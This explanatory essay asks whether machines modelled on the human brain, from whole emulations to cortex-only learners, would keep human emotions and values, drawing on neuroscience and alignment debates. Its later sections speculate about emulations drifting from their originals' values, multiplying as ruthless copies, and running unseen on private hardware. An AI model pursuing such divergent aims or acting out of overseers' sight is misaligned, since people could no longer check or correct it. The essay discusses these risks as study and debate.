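# Whether a machine copied from the human brain would have human emotions and values, and the comparison with psychopathy

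## What "a copy of the brain" can mean, and the terms of the question

Researchers have proposed several ways to build a machine modeled on the human brain. Philosophers, neuroscientists and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether such a machine would have human feelings, values and motives. It might care about what people care about because it works the way they do, or it might reason like a person but care about other things or nothing. Writers often compare a machine that reasons like a person without sharing human concerns to a psychopath, since psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "copy" to mean different things. A builder could copy one person's entire brain, part of a brain, or only the methods by which brains learn, and the answer for one need not hold for the others.

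### Three kinds of copy

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the basic procedure: scan the brain's structure, turn the scan into software, and run the software on suitable hardware. They distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, by whatever route. An emulation matches it by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their notation, a system has a state x that changes from one moment to the next under inputs I and produces outputs O:

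x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the rule that changes the state and g is the rule that turns the state into behaviour. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F and f are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A simulation could produce a remorseful person's words without containing anything that resembles remorse, but an emulation would have to produce them through the same processes as the person did.

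*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model (a program that learns statistical patterns in text) trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

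No model of a brain could meet the strict definition. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's error must stay below the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original might have done. They also distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an "individual" one. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills, so only this kind could inherit a particular person's attachments and convictions.

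Copying a human brain remains hypothetical. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on them predict circuit functions for feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Current models also mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole circuits respond. This gap is probably too large for a model of mood, though it might be tolerable for a model of arithmetic.

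A partial emulation is a working model of only some parts of a brain. The case that matters most here is a model of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Zanichelli and colleagues list as unresolved whether a model of the cortex alone could be a faithful emulation. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are central to drives and emotion, hold only a small share of the brain's neurons, so a "whole brain" model could still lack both.

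A brain-like learner copies even less of the brain. It uses the brain's learning methods, but its builders train it from scratch with a reward they choose. It copies no particular person, so it preserves no one's memories or loyalties. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some people who work on brain emulation hope that AI systems with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Much of the dispute is about whether a shared architecture could make alignment easier when the rewards and upbringing differ.

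### The parts of the brain that matter here

The cortex is central to perception, language and planning. A woman who wants to repay money she borrowed from a friend relies on her cortex to understand what a loan is, remember when it is due and work out what she can spare each month. The structures below the cortex play a larger part in why she cares about repaying it.

One of them is the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates the state of the body. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, traces it to a cluster of cells in very early animals that controlled energy balance and sleep through hormones, and argues that it still does much of the high-level control. When the chemical signal for satiety falls too low, a hunger signal prompts the animal to look for food, and eating raises the satiety signal again. The brainstem, which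 joins the brain to the spinal cord, contains a region called the periaqueductal grey. According to *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience*, different parts of this region organise aversion, appetite and courtship, and responses to conflicts between them. It works with the hypothalamus and the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe that helps to register threats and other emotionally important things.

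Reward signals connect these structures with the cortex. The main source of dopamine in the midbrain's reward system, as *Neural circuits provide insights into reward and aversion* describes it, is the ventral tegmental area, at the top of the brainstem. Its dopamine neurons do more than register that something good has happened. They signal a reward prediction error:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

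*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains that neighbouring inhibitory neurons perform the subtraction by carrying the predicted reward and reducing the dopamine neurons' firing by that amount. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), dopamine neurons therefore fire above their baseline when a reward exceeds expectation, stay at baseline when it is fully expected, and fall below it when an expected reward fails to come. These neurons project to the nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in motivation, and to the prefrontal cortex, and their signal can adjust the strength of synapses until prediction and outcome agree. Suppose the borrower expects a grudging nod for her first instalment and gets warm thanks. On this account, the surprise would produce a burst of dopamine and strengthen whatever led her to pay. By the fifth instalment she would expect the thanks,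 so they would no longer produce a burst.

This textbook picture is too simple. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and a single number does not capture everything they do. Researchers also disagree about where the "reward received" comes from. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, proposes that dopamine neurons get their input from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and cites evidence from humans of a connection in that direction. If he is right, a copy of the cortex alone would contain some of the machinery that marks things as good or bad. But the connection does not explain how the orbitofrontal cortex came to treat food, or a friend's approval, as good.

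### Why the "reptile brain" picture is wrong

*The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) rejects, on several grounds, the triune brain theory, which is the best-known version of the idea that this anatomy consists of an old, emotional brain with a new, rational one on top. In that theory, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean divided the brain into a reptilian layer for movement and basic life functions, an early mammalian "limbic system" for emotion, and a cortex for thought. He described each layer as a biological computer with its own kind of intelligence.

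All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, in different proportions, so evolution did not stack the layers in sequence. Steffen and colleagues compare the human brain to an elephant's trunk, which is an enlarged snout rather than a new organ. The lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split from ours about 520 million years ago, has the circuits of the basal ganglia, which help to select actions. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* (2023) also identifies cell types in its forebrain that probably share an origin with neurons of the mammalian cortex. *Homology of neocortical areas in rats and primates* likewise concludes that the mammalian neocortex expanded from regions that fish and reptiles also have.

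The supposed layers also do not work separately. Emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the amygdala, and the hippocampus, though classed as a "limbic" structure, mainly serves memory. Steffen and colleagues add that the brain's networks are always active to some degree, and that something frightening changes their relative activity rather than switching on a dormant fear circuit.

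Even so, parts of the brain that depend on each other at every moment may still do different work. A boiler and a thermostat heat a house together, but turning the thermostat down does not change how the boiler burns gas. A division of labour in the brain requires only that certain inborn circuits, mostly below the cortex, supply the basic rewards and aversions, and that the cortex does much of the learning about how to act on them. Neither part has to be older or more rational than the other. Cisek, who wants to abandon the idea of a separate cognitive system between perception and action, still describes the earliest hypothalamus as a top-level controller.

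The more serious objection is that the reasoning and the drives may not be separable. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) argues that cognitive abilities in mammals emerge from close coordination between cortical and subcortical regions, not from either alone. If so, removing or replacing the subcortical part might remove the reasoning along with the drives. Anatomy alone does not establish how much would be lost.

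### Affect, drives, goals and values

Affect covers emotion, mood and feeling. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, a philosophical and legal study of the comparison with psychopathy, Nerantzi (2025) describes emotions as short-lived, directed at something, and made up of several components. The borrower's guilt is an example. She judges that she is letting her friend down, her stomach tightens, the feeling is unpleasant, her face may show it, she is inclined to make amends, and her attention keeps returning to the money. A low mood, by contrast, might have no obvious object. A machine could have some of an emotion's components without the rest, such as the judgement and the inclination without the unpleasant feeling. Sandberg and Bostrom treat felt experience as a separate criterion of success and leave it unexamined. Much about what a machine would pursue can be studied without knowing whether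 it feels anything.

An innate drive is an inborn source of reward or aversion, such as hunger or distress at another's pain. Nobody is born with a drive to repay loans. The borrower's wish to repay her friend comes from more general drives, perhaps discomfort at a friend's displeasure, and from years of learning about money and promises. A goal is an outcome a person plans towards, in this case repayment. She may want to repay for its own sake, or only so that she can borrow again. A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, which for her might be the friend's welfare or keeping her word. One way to tell whether she is acting on such a value or only wants to borrow again is to ask whether she would still pay if the friend had forgotten the loan.

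A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning agent and so shapes what it comes to pursue. In a machine, the designers write or train this rule. The nearest equivalent in a brain is the set of innate drives and the circuits that turn them into reward signals. A person can hold a value even when the reward that helped form it is absent. For example, the borrower's parents may have praised her as a child for returning what she borrowed, and she now returns things when nobody is there to praise her. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. She shows it when she draws up a budget and takes an extra shift, but a debtor who plans to move to another city and leave no address may be just as skilled.

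That second debtor brings the discussion to psychopathy. The standard instrument for assessing it in adults is the psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R). Psychologists commonly group most of its 20 items under two factors, emotional detachment and antisocial conduct. Emotional detachment includes shallow affect, lack of remorse, callousness and manipulation. Antisocial conduct includes impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor control of behaviour and juvenile delinquency. The comparison with machines rests mainly on emotional detachment, and Nerantzi restricts it to people who have the core emotional traits without the erratic and impulsive behaviour. The comparison also depends on the difference between cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A debtor with plenty of cognitive empathy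 and very little affective empathy could see how worried his friend is about the money and use the worry to borrow more.

### Four views

Four views recur, and the borrower's case shows how they differ. The first is that a faithful emulation keeps its original's emotions and values, so an emulation of the borrower would feel guilty about the debt, or at least have a state that affects its actions as guilt affects hers. The second is that a copied cortex would have no goals of its own. It would know what debts are and how people repay them, but would not want to repay any. The third is that a brain-like learner would reason like a human without human concern. Its goals would come from its designers' reward function and might not include the friend's welfare. The fourth is that reasoning cannot work without emotion, so a machine without emotion would do even the budget badly.

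The claims about emulations and about copied cortices are about different things, so both could be true. They conflict only if the borrower's cortex, after decades of living with her drives, has stored enough of what she cares about to go on caring without them. The emulation view and the brain-like-learner view are compatible for the same reason, but they differ on where human values would come from. An emulation inherits the results of the borrower's drives and upbringing. A fresh learner has neither, so anyone who expects it to have human values too must think the brain's learning methods are enough to produce them. Those who expect a copied cortex to have no goals and those who expect an unconcerned learner largely agree that the cortex gets its motives from elsewhere. They disagree about whether to picture the cortex by itself, as a neutral instrument, or attached to some other source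 of reward, which a useful machine would probably need.

The view that reasoning needs emotion conflicts most directly with the idea of a capable cortex that wants nothing, since it implies that such a cortex could not choose well between options. Whether it also conflicts with the idea of an unconcerned learner depends on which emotions reasoning needs. A bare reward signal may be enough, or reasoning may need something closer to guilt and sympathy. Supporters of this view agree with supporters of the emulation view that a complete copy would have emotions. But if someone deleted the affect from an emulation of the borrower and left everything else in place, those who think reasoning needs emotion would expect her planning to fail too. The emulation view makes no prediction about that case because it concerns faithful copies.

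## The view that a faithful emulation keeps its original's emotions and values

On this view, what a person wants depends on how the parts of her brain affect one another and on the signals they get from her body. A faithful emulation reproduces those effects, so it reproduces her wants too.

There is good evidence that motives depend on the physical state of the brain. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, points out that doctors change people's moods and motivation by changing their brain chemistry, for example with drugs that slow the reuptake of serotonin. This doesn't show that the right organisation is enough to produce motives, so the argument also needs functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a desire because of its causes and effects, whatever its material. Mandelbaum finds functionalism reasonable for beliefs, since a state that perception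 never caused and that never influenced reasoning or action would hardly be a belief. He thinks it much less secure for motives and feelings.

The claim that software could reproduce the brain's organisation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. This means that at some level of detail between single atoms and the whole brain, a simpler rule can stand in for everything smaller. Computers have such a level, so an emulator can copy a machine's logic and ignore its electric currents. But nobody can predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is not feasible if brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect.

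In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, the consensus was that the level of detail needed for emulation lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals within each neuron. That range is wide for emotion, because the simplest of these models on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale leaves out the chemical modulation of neurons.

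Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that builders would need a database of the brain's components and the rules by which each one responds to its neighbours, but not an explanation of how the whole brain produces thought or feeling. If so, nobody would have to understand guilt to copy it. This appeals to people who doubt that anyone can write human values into a machine by hand. But the copy would also be hard to check, because engineers could not look for guilt in the code and would have to judge by the emulation's behaviour, such as whether it repaid its debts.

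The view applies only to faithful emulations. If an emulation of the borrower drew up an excellent budget but never thought of her friend, it would not refute the view, because it would not behave as her brain would and so would not be faithful. Critics have a stronger case when they question whether anyone could build a faithful emulation, and whether it would stay faithful.

### Motives and conscious feeling

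An emulation might act on something like guilt without feeling anything. Sandberg and Bostrom think it could pass for the original person among people who knew her, and that this doesn't depend on answering a deep question in metaphysics. For it to have her experiences, the same mental state must also be able to occur in different physical materials.

The philosopher David Chalmers believes that a faithful emulation can keep its original's emotions and values. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes two ways of moving a mind to a computer: replacing parts of the brain over time, or scanning the brain and loading the result. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he sets out a principle that covers both: if a system has the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system and is in the corresponding state, it has exactly the same kind of experiences.

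Chalmers's argument, as IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarises it, begins with a perfect upload, then turns to gradual replacement to address doubts that the upload is conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced the borrower's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. She would talk and act as before, so even if her experience were fading, she would sincerely insist that her guilt hurt as much as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind, and concludes that her experience would most likely stay the same throughout.

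Other philosophers disagree. Mogensen's reply in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* depends on an assumption about the holistic structure of conscious neural activity, and he regards this dependence as its greatest weakness. Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, sees little reason to think that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all. According to Mandelbaum, the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Software could be conscious if, as some theories hold, a state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it, or when many processes such as reasoning and speech can use it. Another theory holds that consciousness requires the specific biological machinery of the brain, which would rule out a conscious upload. Nobody yet knows which theory is correct.

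Mandelbaum suggests that this dispute might spread to motives. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it would do nothing. This worry is serious for a crude copy but weaker for a faithful emulation, because an upload that sat idle would not be behaving like its original. If the emulation of the borrower sends the money every month, and would send it even if her friend had forgotten the loan, then something inside it functions as a motive, whether or not the emulation feels anything.

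### What a copy would need to include

Mandelbaum mainly argues that a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, would not be enough to copy a mind. It omits neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine. Even in *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can quickly make a person calm or excited, probably without altering her connectome. The connectome alone therefore doesn't determine which of these states a copy would be in, or perhaps even whether it could be in either.

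Sandberg and Bostrom agree that this chemistry matters, and say that modelling all the modulatory interactions is probably crucial because they affect mood, learning and perception. When they wrote, researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and expected to find around 50 more transmitters. Some of these substances also spread beyond the synapse that releases them. Simulations suggest that dopamine from a single release can have detectable effects up to about 20 micrometres away, so even a complete list of connections would not show every cell it reaches.

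The brain also responds to chemicals from the rest of the body. Steroid hormones come from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and the hypothalamus turns signals about nutrients and salt into hunger and thirst. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this chemistry to be fairly easy to simulate. The human body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 relevant compounds, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, which is slower than neurons fire. Simple models of nutrients and hormones might be enough to produce a realistic response to a meal.

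Mandelbaum likewise treats a missing body as a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a brain could also give it inputs, outputs and objects to interact with. This may be too optimistic for emotion. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" simulated body, which lets the emulation function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels like the original. The borrower's guilt includes a tightening stomach, and a merely adequate body might let her emulation walk and talk without sending back that signal.

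Simulating the subcortical structures should take little extra computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the spinal cord, with some 13.5 million neurons, would add a negligible load, and the hypothalamus and brainstem are also small compared with the whole brain. Getting the chemistry of these structures right is harder.

Some losses in copying would probably not matter much. A scan of preserved tissue would miss the brain's activity at the moment of preservation, including neuromodulators still diffusing between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the emulation to wake with amnesia for the period just before, but not as a different person. People whose brain activity stopped for a time after they nearly drowned in cold water have recovered and were still themselves. The borrower's copy might likewise lose her mood from that day but keep her sense of obligation.

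### How far emulation has come

Researchers have mapped the full wiring of the roundworm and of the adult fruit fly's brain, and they are checking maps of whole larval zebrafish brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest dense map from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map ten times that volume, which is only 2–3% of the mouse brain.

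Cost is one obstacle to mapping the rest. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

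Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's nervous system. Recordings last minutes to hours, usually with the animal's head fixed in place, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. These limits make motivation hard to model. Hunger, for example, builds up over hours and shows most clearly when an animal is free to look for food.

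Models of small animals have nonetheless improved. Researchers have connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a simulated body and environment, and it reproduces basic behaviours. Embodied models of larval zebrafish reproduce the reflex by which the fish swims along with a moving scene. Simulations on the scale of the human brain have run on supercomputers, but only as feasibility tests with simplified neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the main report, rates 12 landmark simulations as strong on connectivity and weak on checks against behaviour.

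None of these models, nor those of the fruit fly's feeding and grooming circuits, reproduces a drive. A hungry fly and a well-fed one have much the same wiring, yet the hungry fly goes after sugar and the other may ignore it. A model that predicts which neurons respond to sugar helps explain how a fly feeds. To explain why it wants to feed, the model would also need an internal state that changes as the fly goes without food and alters the feeding circuits to match. In real brains, neuromodulators are largely responsible for this, and most models still omit them.

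Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose in *From Pixels to Minds* that AI itself may eventually produce better simulations. In mammals, modellers will also have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure, because physical limits make it very hard to record every cell in a large brain.

### Whether a copy would stay like its original

A faithful emulation of the borrower would wake in a strange situation. Unless the builders had also scanned her spinal cord, she might be unable to move her simulated body for what felt like months. Sandberg and Bostrom think people could perhaps adapt to a basic virtual environment but would probably find it confining. Early emulations would probably run slower than a living brain, but later ones might run much faster, and their owners could duplicate or edit them.

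Any of this might change what she cared about. At a thousand times human speed, she would live through a thousand years for each year of her friend's life, longer than any human has ever had to keep a promise. If there were two of her, both would remember taking the loan, and each might leave the other to repay it. Someone with access to the software might also find a way to weaken whatever produced her guilt.

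Defenders can reply that the original would change too. If someone had shut the borrower in a small room for decades, she might have stopped caring about the loan, and an emulation that changed in the same way would still be faithful. I think this reply successfully defends the claim about copying.

 It is much less help to anyone who plans to rely on the copy.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong that argues for uploading, makes the same concession. It distinguishes a weak claim, that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, from a strong one, that an emulation could share its original's aims almost perfectly. The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one holds for some people. But an emulation would have to keep studying its original to know what she currently wanted, and the author suspects that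 in most cases their aims would eventually diverge.

People usually approve of how their values have changed, but this is weak evidence that the change doesn't matter. They judge it by their new values, so almost any change would pass that test. A better test is whether the borrower, before the scan, would have approved of what her copy came to want.

Errors in the model could cause a different kind of drift. Over months, living neurons grow and retract branches, and some brain regions add new cells. Sandberg and Bostrom say that builders could probably ignore the new cells if the emulation only had to be faithful for a few days. An emulation might therefore match the borrower for an afternoon but diverge from her over a year. The defence that the original would change too does not cover this divergence, because it would be unrelated to how she would have changed.

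### Copying harmful values

A faithful emulation has whatever values its original has. An emulation of the debtor who planned to leave town would plan to leave town. An emulation of a person with psychopathy would be callous for the same reasons as that person, so a perfect copy of a human mind could still be the kind of machine that people fear. An emulation of a person with strong feelings could also be dangerous, since a fanatic may love his family deeply and want terrible things for everyone else.

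Emulation could also increase the harm such people can do. Mandelbaum cites the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) to support the claim that a large supply of cheap human-level minds would transform the economy. Ten thousand copies of a ruthless person, working quickly and trusting one another, could do far more harm than he could alone.

Supporters of uploading have two answers. Builders could carefully choose the first people to upload, and they could upload many people, so that the decent ones could restrain the others as they do now. Careful selection would help, but the selectors would have great power and might choose people who thought like themselves. Mutual restraint works best among people of roughly equal power, so it would work less well against an emulation that ran much faster than the rest, or one whose owner kept it on private hardware where nobody could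 see what it did.

Supporters also argue that most people care about others to some degree, while a machine built in some other way might not care at all. This is a fair argument for uploading an ordinary person, but it is weaker if anyone could be uploaded.

### Uploading as a route to alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats emulation as proof that a solution exists. If someone scanned the borrower's brain and ran the copy faster, the copy would be more capable than she is and would still want most of what she wants. So a more intelligent agent can, in principle, share the aims of a less intelligent one. The argument depends on the copy being faithful, and it covers only alignment with one person, at the start.

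The post also conjectures that essentially the only way for a machine to serve someone well across many kinds of situation is to know her so thoroughly that its model of her becomes an emulation. Ordinary friendship seems to count against this, since the borrower's friend can wish her well, and act on it, with only a rough idea of what goes on in her head. The author replies that friends are close to the extent that they can simulate each other. That may be true of understanding a friend, but wanting her to do well seems to require much less.

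Since nobody can scan a human brain in enough detail, the post proposes approximating an emulation by training a system to predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain and body. At first the system could succeed by detecting a choice she had just made, so the trainers would give it recordings from longer and longer before each action, until it had to work out what she would choose. They would start with an untrained system rather than a large existing model, so that if the training failed, the result would probably not be much more intelligent than she is.

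A system that predicts well might still be only a simulation rather than an emulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and behave quite differently in situations outside its training. Brain recordings provide much more information than a diary, which should bring the system closer to an emulation, but they do not guarantee that its internal processes match hers. The author considers the biggest problem to be creating a training environment in which the system has to predict only the person, and not the outside world as well. The author also expects emulations to use computing power less efficiently than conventional AI, so a developer who cared only about performance would have little reason to choose them.

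### Stopping at a partial emulation

Builders might never complete a whole brain. They may well get the cortex working first, because most of the progress in mammals has been there. The largest dense maps of mouse and human brain tissue come from the cortex, as do the largest recordings in mice, which cover about a million neurons. Modellers have also built biophysically detailed circuits of the cortex. Its circuits are fairly similar from one area to the next, so a good model of one patch might serve for many others. The hypothalamus, by contrast, contains many small groups of cells with different jobs. If a project ran out of money once its cortex worked, it might leave a machine that could perceive and plan but lacked much of what makes the borrower care about her friend. The inventor and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins proposes building a cortex-only machine on purpose.

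One reply is that a scan captures the whole brain at once. The maps of the fruit fly include the regions that regulate its drives, and a map of a mouse brain could in principle include them too. But to build a working model, researchers also need recordings that show how each neuron behaves, and these are scarcest for deep regions and chemical signals. They could therefore map the wiring of an entire human brain and still be able to simulate only the cortex well.

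Some people who worry about AI risk would welcome a finished emulation but think emulation research does more harm than good. They argue that projects will copy the brain in stages, because some parts are much harder to copy than others. Along the way, researchers would learn how to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent, such as the rules by which neurons learn. AI developers could use those discoveries to build more powerful systems without human values. The research would therefore increase the danger until it was nearly complete, and only then reduce it. Engineers could add to the danger by using machine learning to fill the gaps in an unfinished emulation, which might make it more capable without making it more human.

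Builders could try to avoid this in several ways. They could work in a single secret project, but it would need many people over many years, and some of what they learned would probably leak. They could try to copy the brain without understanding it, although the tools for copying a whole brain would also copy a useful piece of one. They could leave out the slow changes that let neurons learn, which would be safer, but the emulation could not form lasting memories and would be of little use. Mapping the brain's wiring looks like the most defensible part of the work, and even some critics of emulation think it might do more good than harm, because a map alone does not show how the brain learns.

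The case for harm depends on whether AI developers can still learn something from brains. The critics accept that neuroscience may have contributed little to AI so far, and say this is because of how little of the brain anyone can emulate yet. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If AI developers build human-level systems without help from this field, its partial results will add less to the danger, but a finished emulation may also come too late to help with alignment.

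## The view that a copied cortex would have no goals of its own

Jeff Hawkins wants to build a machine that learns as the cortex does but lacks the structures behind hunger, fear and attachment. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that such a machine would be intelligent but would want nothing, so it would not decide by itself to harm people. He would copy the cortex's basic circuit and let it learn from the beginning, without scanning anyone's brain. His argument is weaker for a partial emulation of the borrower, because her cortex would already have spent decades connected to her drives.

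### The cortex as a map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, he explains how he thinks the cortex does this. It contains about 150,000 columns, and each learns its own models of things. To predict what a fingertip will feel on a coffee cup, a column has to represent where the finger is relative to the cup. Columns for touch and vision each have partial evidence, and they reach a consensus through long-range connections. If the cup is unexpectedly hot, the prediction fails and the model changes. Hawkins thinks people learn mathematics and politics in the same way, so the borrower would learn her way around a loan agreement much as she learned her way around her kitchen.

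Hawkins compares a copied cortex's model of the world to a map, which people can use to solve problems but which has no intentions. One borrower can use a street map to take the money she owes to her friend's house, and another can use the same map to leave town without repaying. Hawkins traces the wish to live to evolution, which gave it to both clever and simple animals. A hummingbird cares for its young without much intelligence. A machine could therefore understand the world in detail and not care whether anyone switched it off.

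Some evidence suggests that the cortex is a general-purpose learner. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, describe experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, which then developed fine visual abilities. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading braille. If cortex can learn to process sight or touch depending on its input, it probably has few specific goals built in, though these experiments tested the senses rather than motives.

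Hawkins's own theory makes the cortex more active than a map. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) cites evidence that columns throughout the cortex send signals to motor regions, and treats each column as a semi-independent system that learns by moving. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software built on the theory, whose modules use their models to choose actions as well as to recognise objects. Unlike a map, a system that learns by moving needs some way to choose where to move next. That could be a simple rule, such as looking wherever the model is least certain, which is far from a wish to live.

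### A question-answering tool

Supporters of Hawkins's idea argue that emotions originate outside the cortex and that the cortex needs emotions to create goals. If both claims are true, a cortex without the rest of the brain would create no goals.

On this basis they propose tools that would answer questions in a single field, such as medicine or law. Engineers would give each tool an artificial cortex and, outside it, two permanent goals: to learn about the world and to answer users' questions. A novelty detector would count the tool's experiences and direct it towards unfamiliar ones. Another mechanism would check whether its predictions were improving, so that it did not keep studying something unlearnable, and a time limit would stop it if it could not find an answer. When it was unsure what a user preferred, it would ask. Human experts would train it over many years, and it would have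 no access to factories or transport. Its supporters conclude that such a tool would pose no existential risk, because it would never start doing anything to hurt or kill humanity.

The claim that the cortex needs emotions to create goals has less support than the rest of the argument, and its supporters call the evidence indirect. They point out that an animal without basic emotions would not make the effort to feed itself or escape danger. They also cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who made disastrous decisions after brain damage had blunted their emotions. Their third example is a person who puts on a virtual-reality headset, intending to enjoy a roller coaster ride to the end, until nausea creates a new goal and the person takes the headset off.

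The roller coaster example shows that a feeling can be enough to create a goal, but supporters accept that it doesn't show that every goal needs a feeling. To supply the missing step, they argue that a cortex cut off from emotion would contain only map-like models and so would have no goals, but this assumes the conclusion they set out to prove. The formal argument therefore still depends on Hawkins's comparison with a map.

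### Whether emotions start below the cortex

The evidence that emotions originate outside the cortex is much better. Most of it comes from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who stimulated animals' brains with weak electric currents. He looked for places where the current reliably produced a coherent emotional action, then tested whether the animal found the stimulation pleasant or unpleasant. In an early experiment, he made rats attack in two ways. The rats worked to switch the current off when it produced an angry attack on another rat, but worked to switch it on when it produced a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse. Both behaviors look like aggression, but only the first seems to involve anything like anger.

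Panksepp used such methods, along with drugs and small lesions, to identify seven basic emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the distress of separation. The sites that produce them are concentrated below the cortex. According to Davis and Montag, nobody has produced comparably clear emotional behaviour by stimulating the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They add, however, that stimulating the anterior cingulate, an evolutionarily older part of the cortex, has produced muted laughter.

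Lesion studies in cats show how the parts of the rage system depend on one another. Stimulating the amygdala makes a cat attack, but not if the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal grey is damaged. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey makes a cat attack even without the other two. Cats with small lesions in one part of the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed at or attacked a dog that confronted them.

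Researchers have also removed the cortex from newborn rats. The animals grew up to play as much as other rats, and six of eight females raised litters. Panksepp's group asked 16 graduate students to watch two young rats for half an hour and say which one had no cortex. Most chose wrongly. The rats without a cortex did pin their partners less often and for less time, but further tests suggested that this was because they moved and felt touch less well, not because they were less keen to play. By contrast, a much smaller lesion in the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, cut pinning by 73% and made rats less likely to start a game.

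People can also show emotion with very little cortex. Children with hydranencephaly lose most of it before birth, for example through a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. For *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) read more than 26,000 messages in an internet group for their families and spent a week with five of the families, filming the children for four hours. The children smiled and laughed, arched their backs and cried when something displeased them, and responded differently to people they knew. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys, and showed pleasure when they did.

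This is a small group, and Merker relied heavily on parents, who may read more into a child's face than a stranger would. The loss of cortex is also seldom complete. Merker doubts that the remnants explain the behaviour, because the cortex that survives is often visual and almost never auditory, yet the children generally hear better than they see. Their poor sight proves little, since the condition often damages the optic nerve too. Their responses to voices and tunes are harder to explain if those responses depend on the auditory cortex.

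An adult case supports the same conclusion. Davis and Montag describe Patient B., a man who lost the amygdala, the insula and much of the surrounding cortex on both sides of his brain to encephalitis. Strangers, researchers and his wife all thought he still had a full range of appropriate emotions. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* quotes an interview with a patient who lost the whole insula to the same infection. When the interviewer suggested that his mind might belong to someone else, the patient asked when the transplant had taken place.

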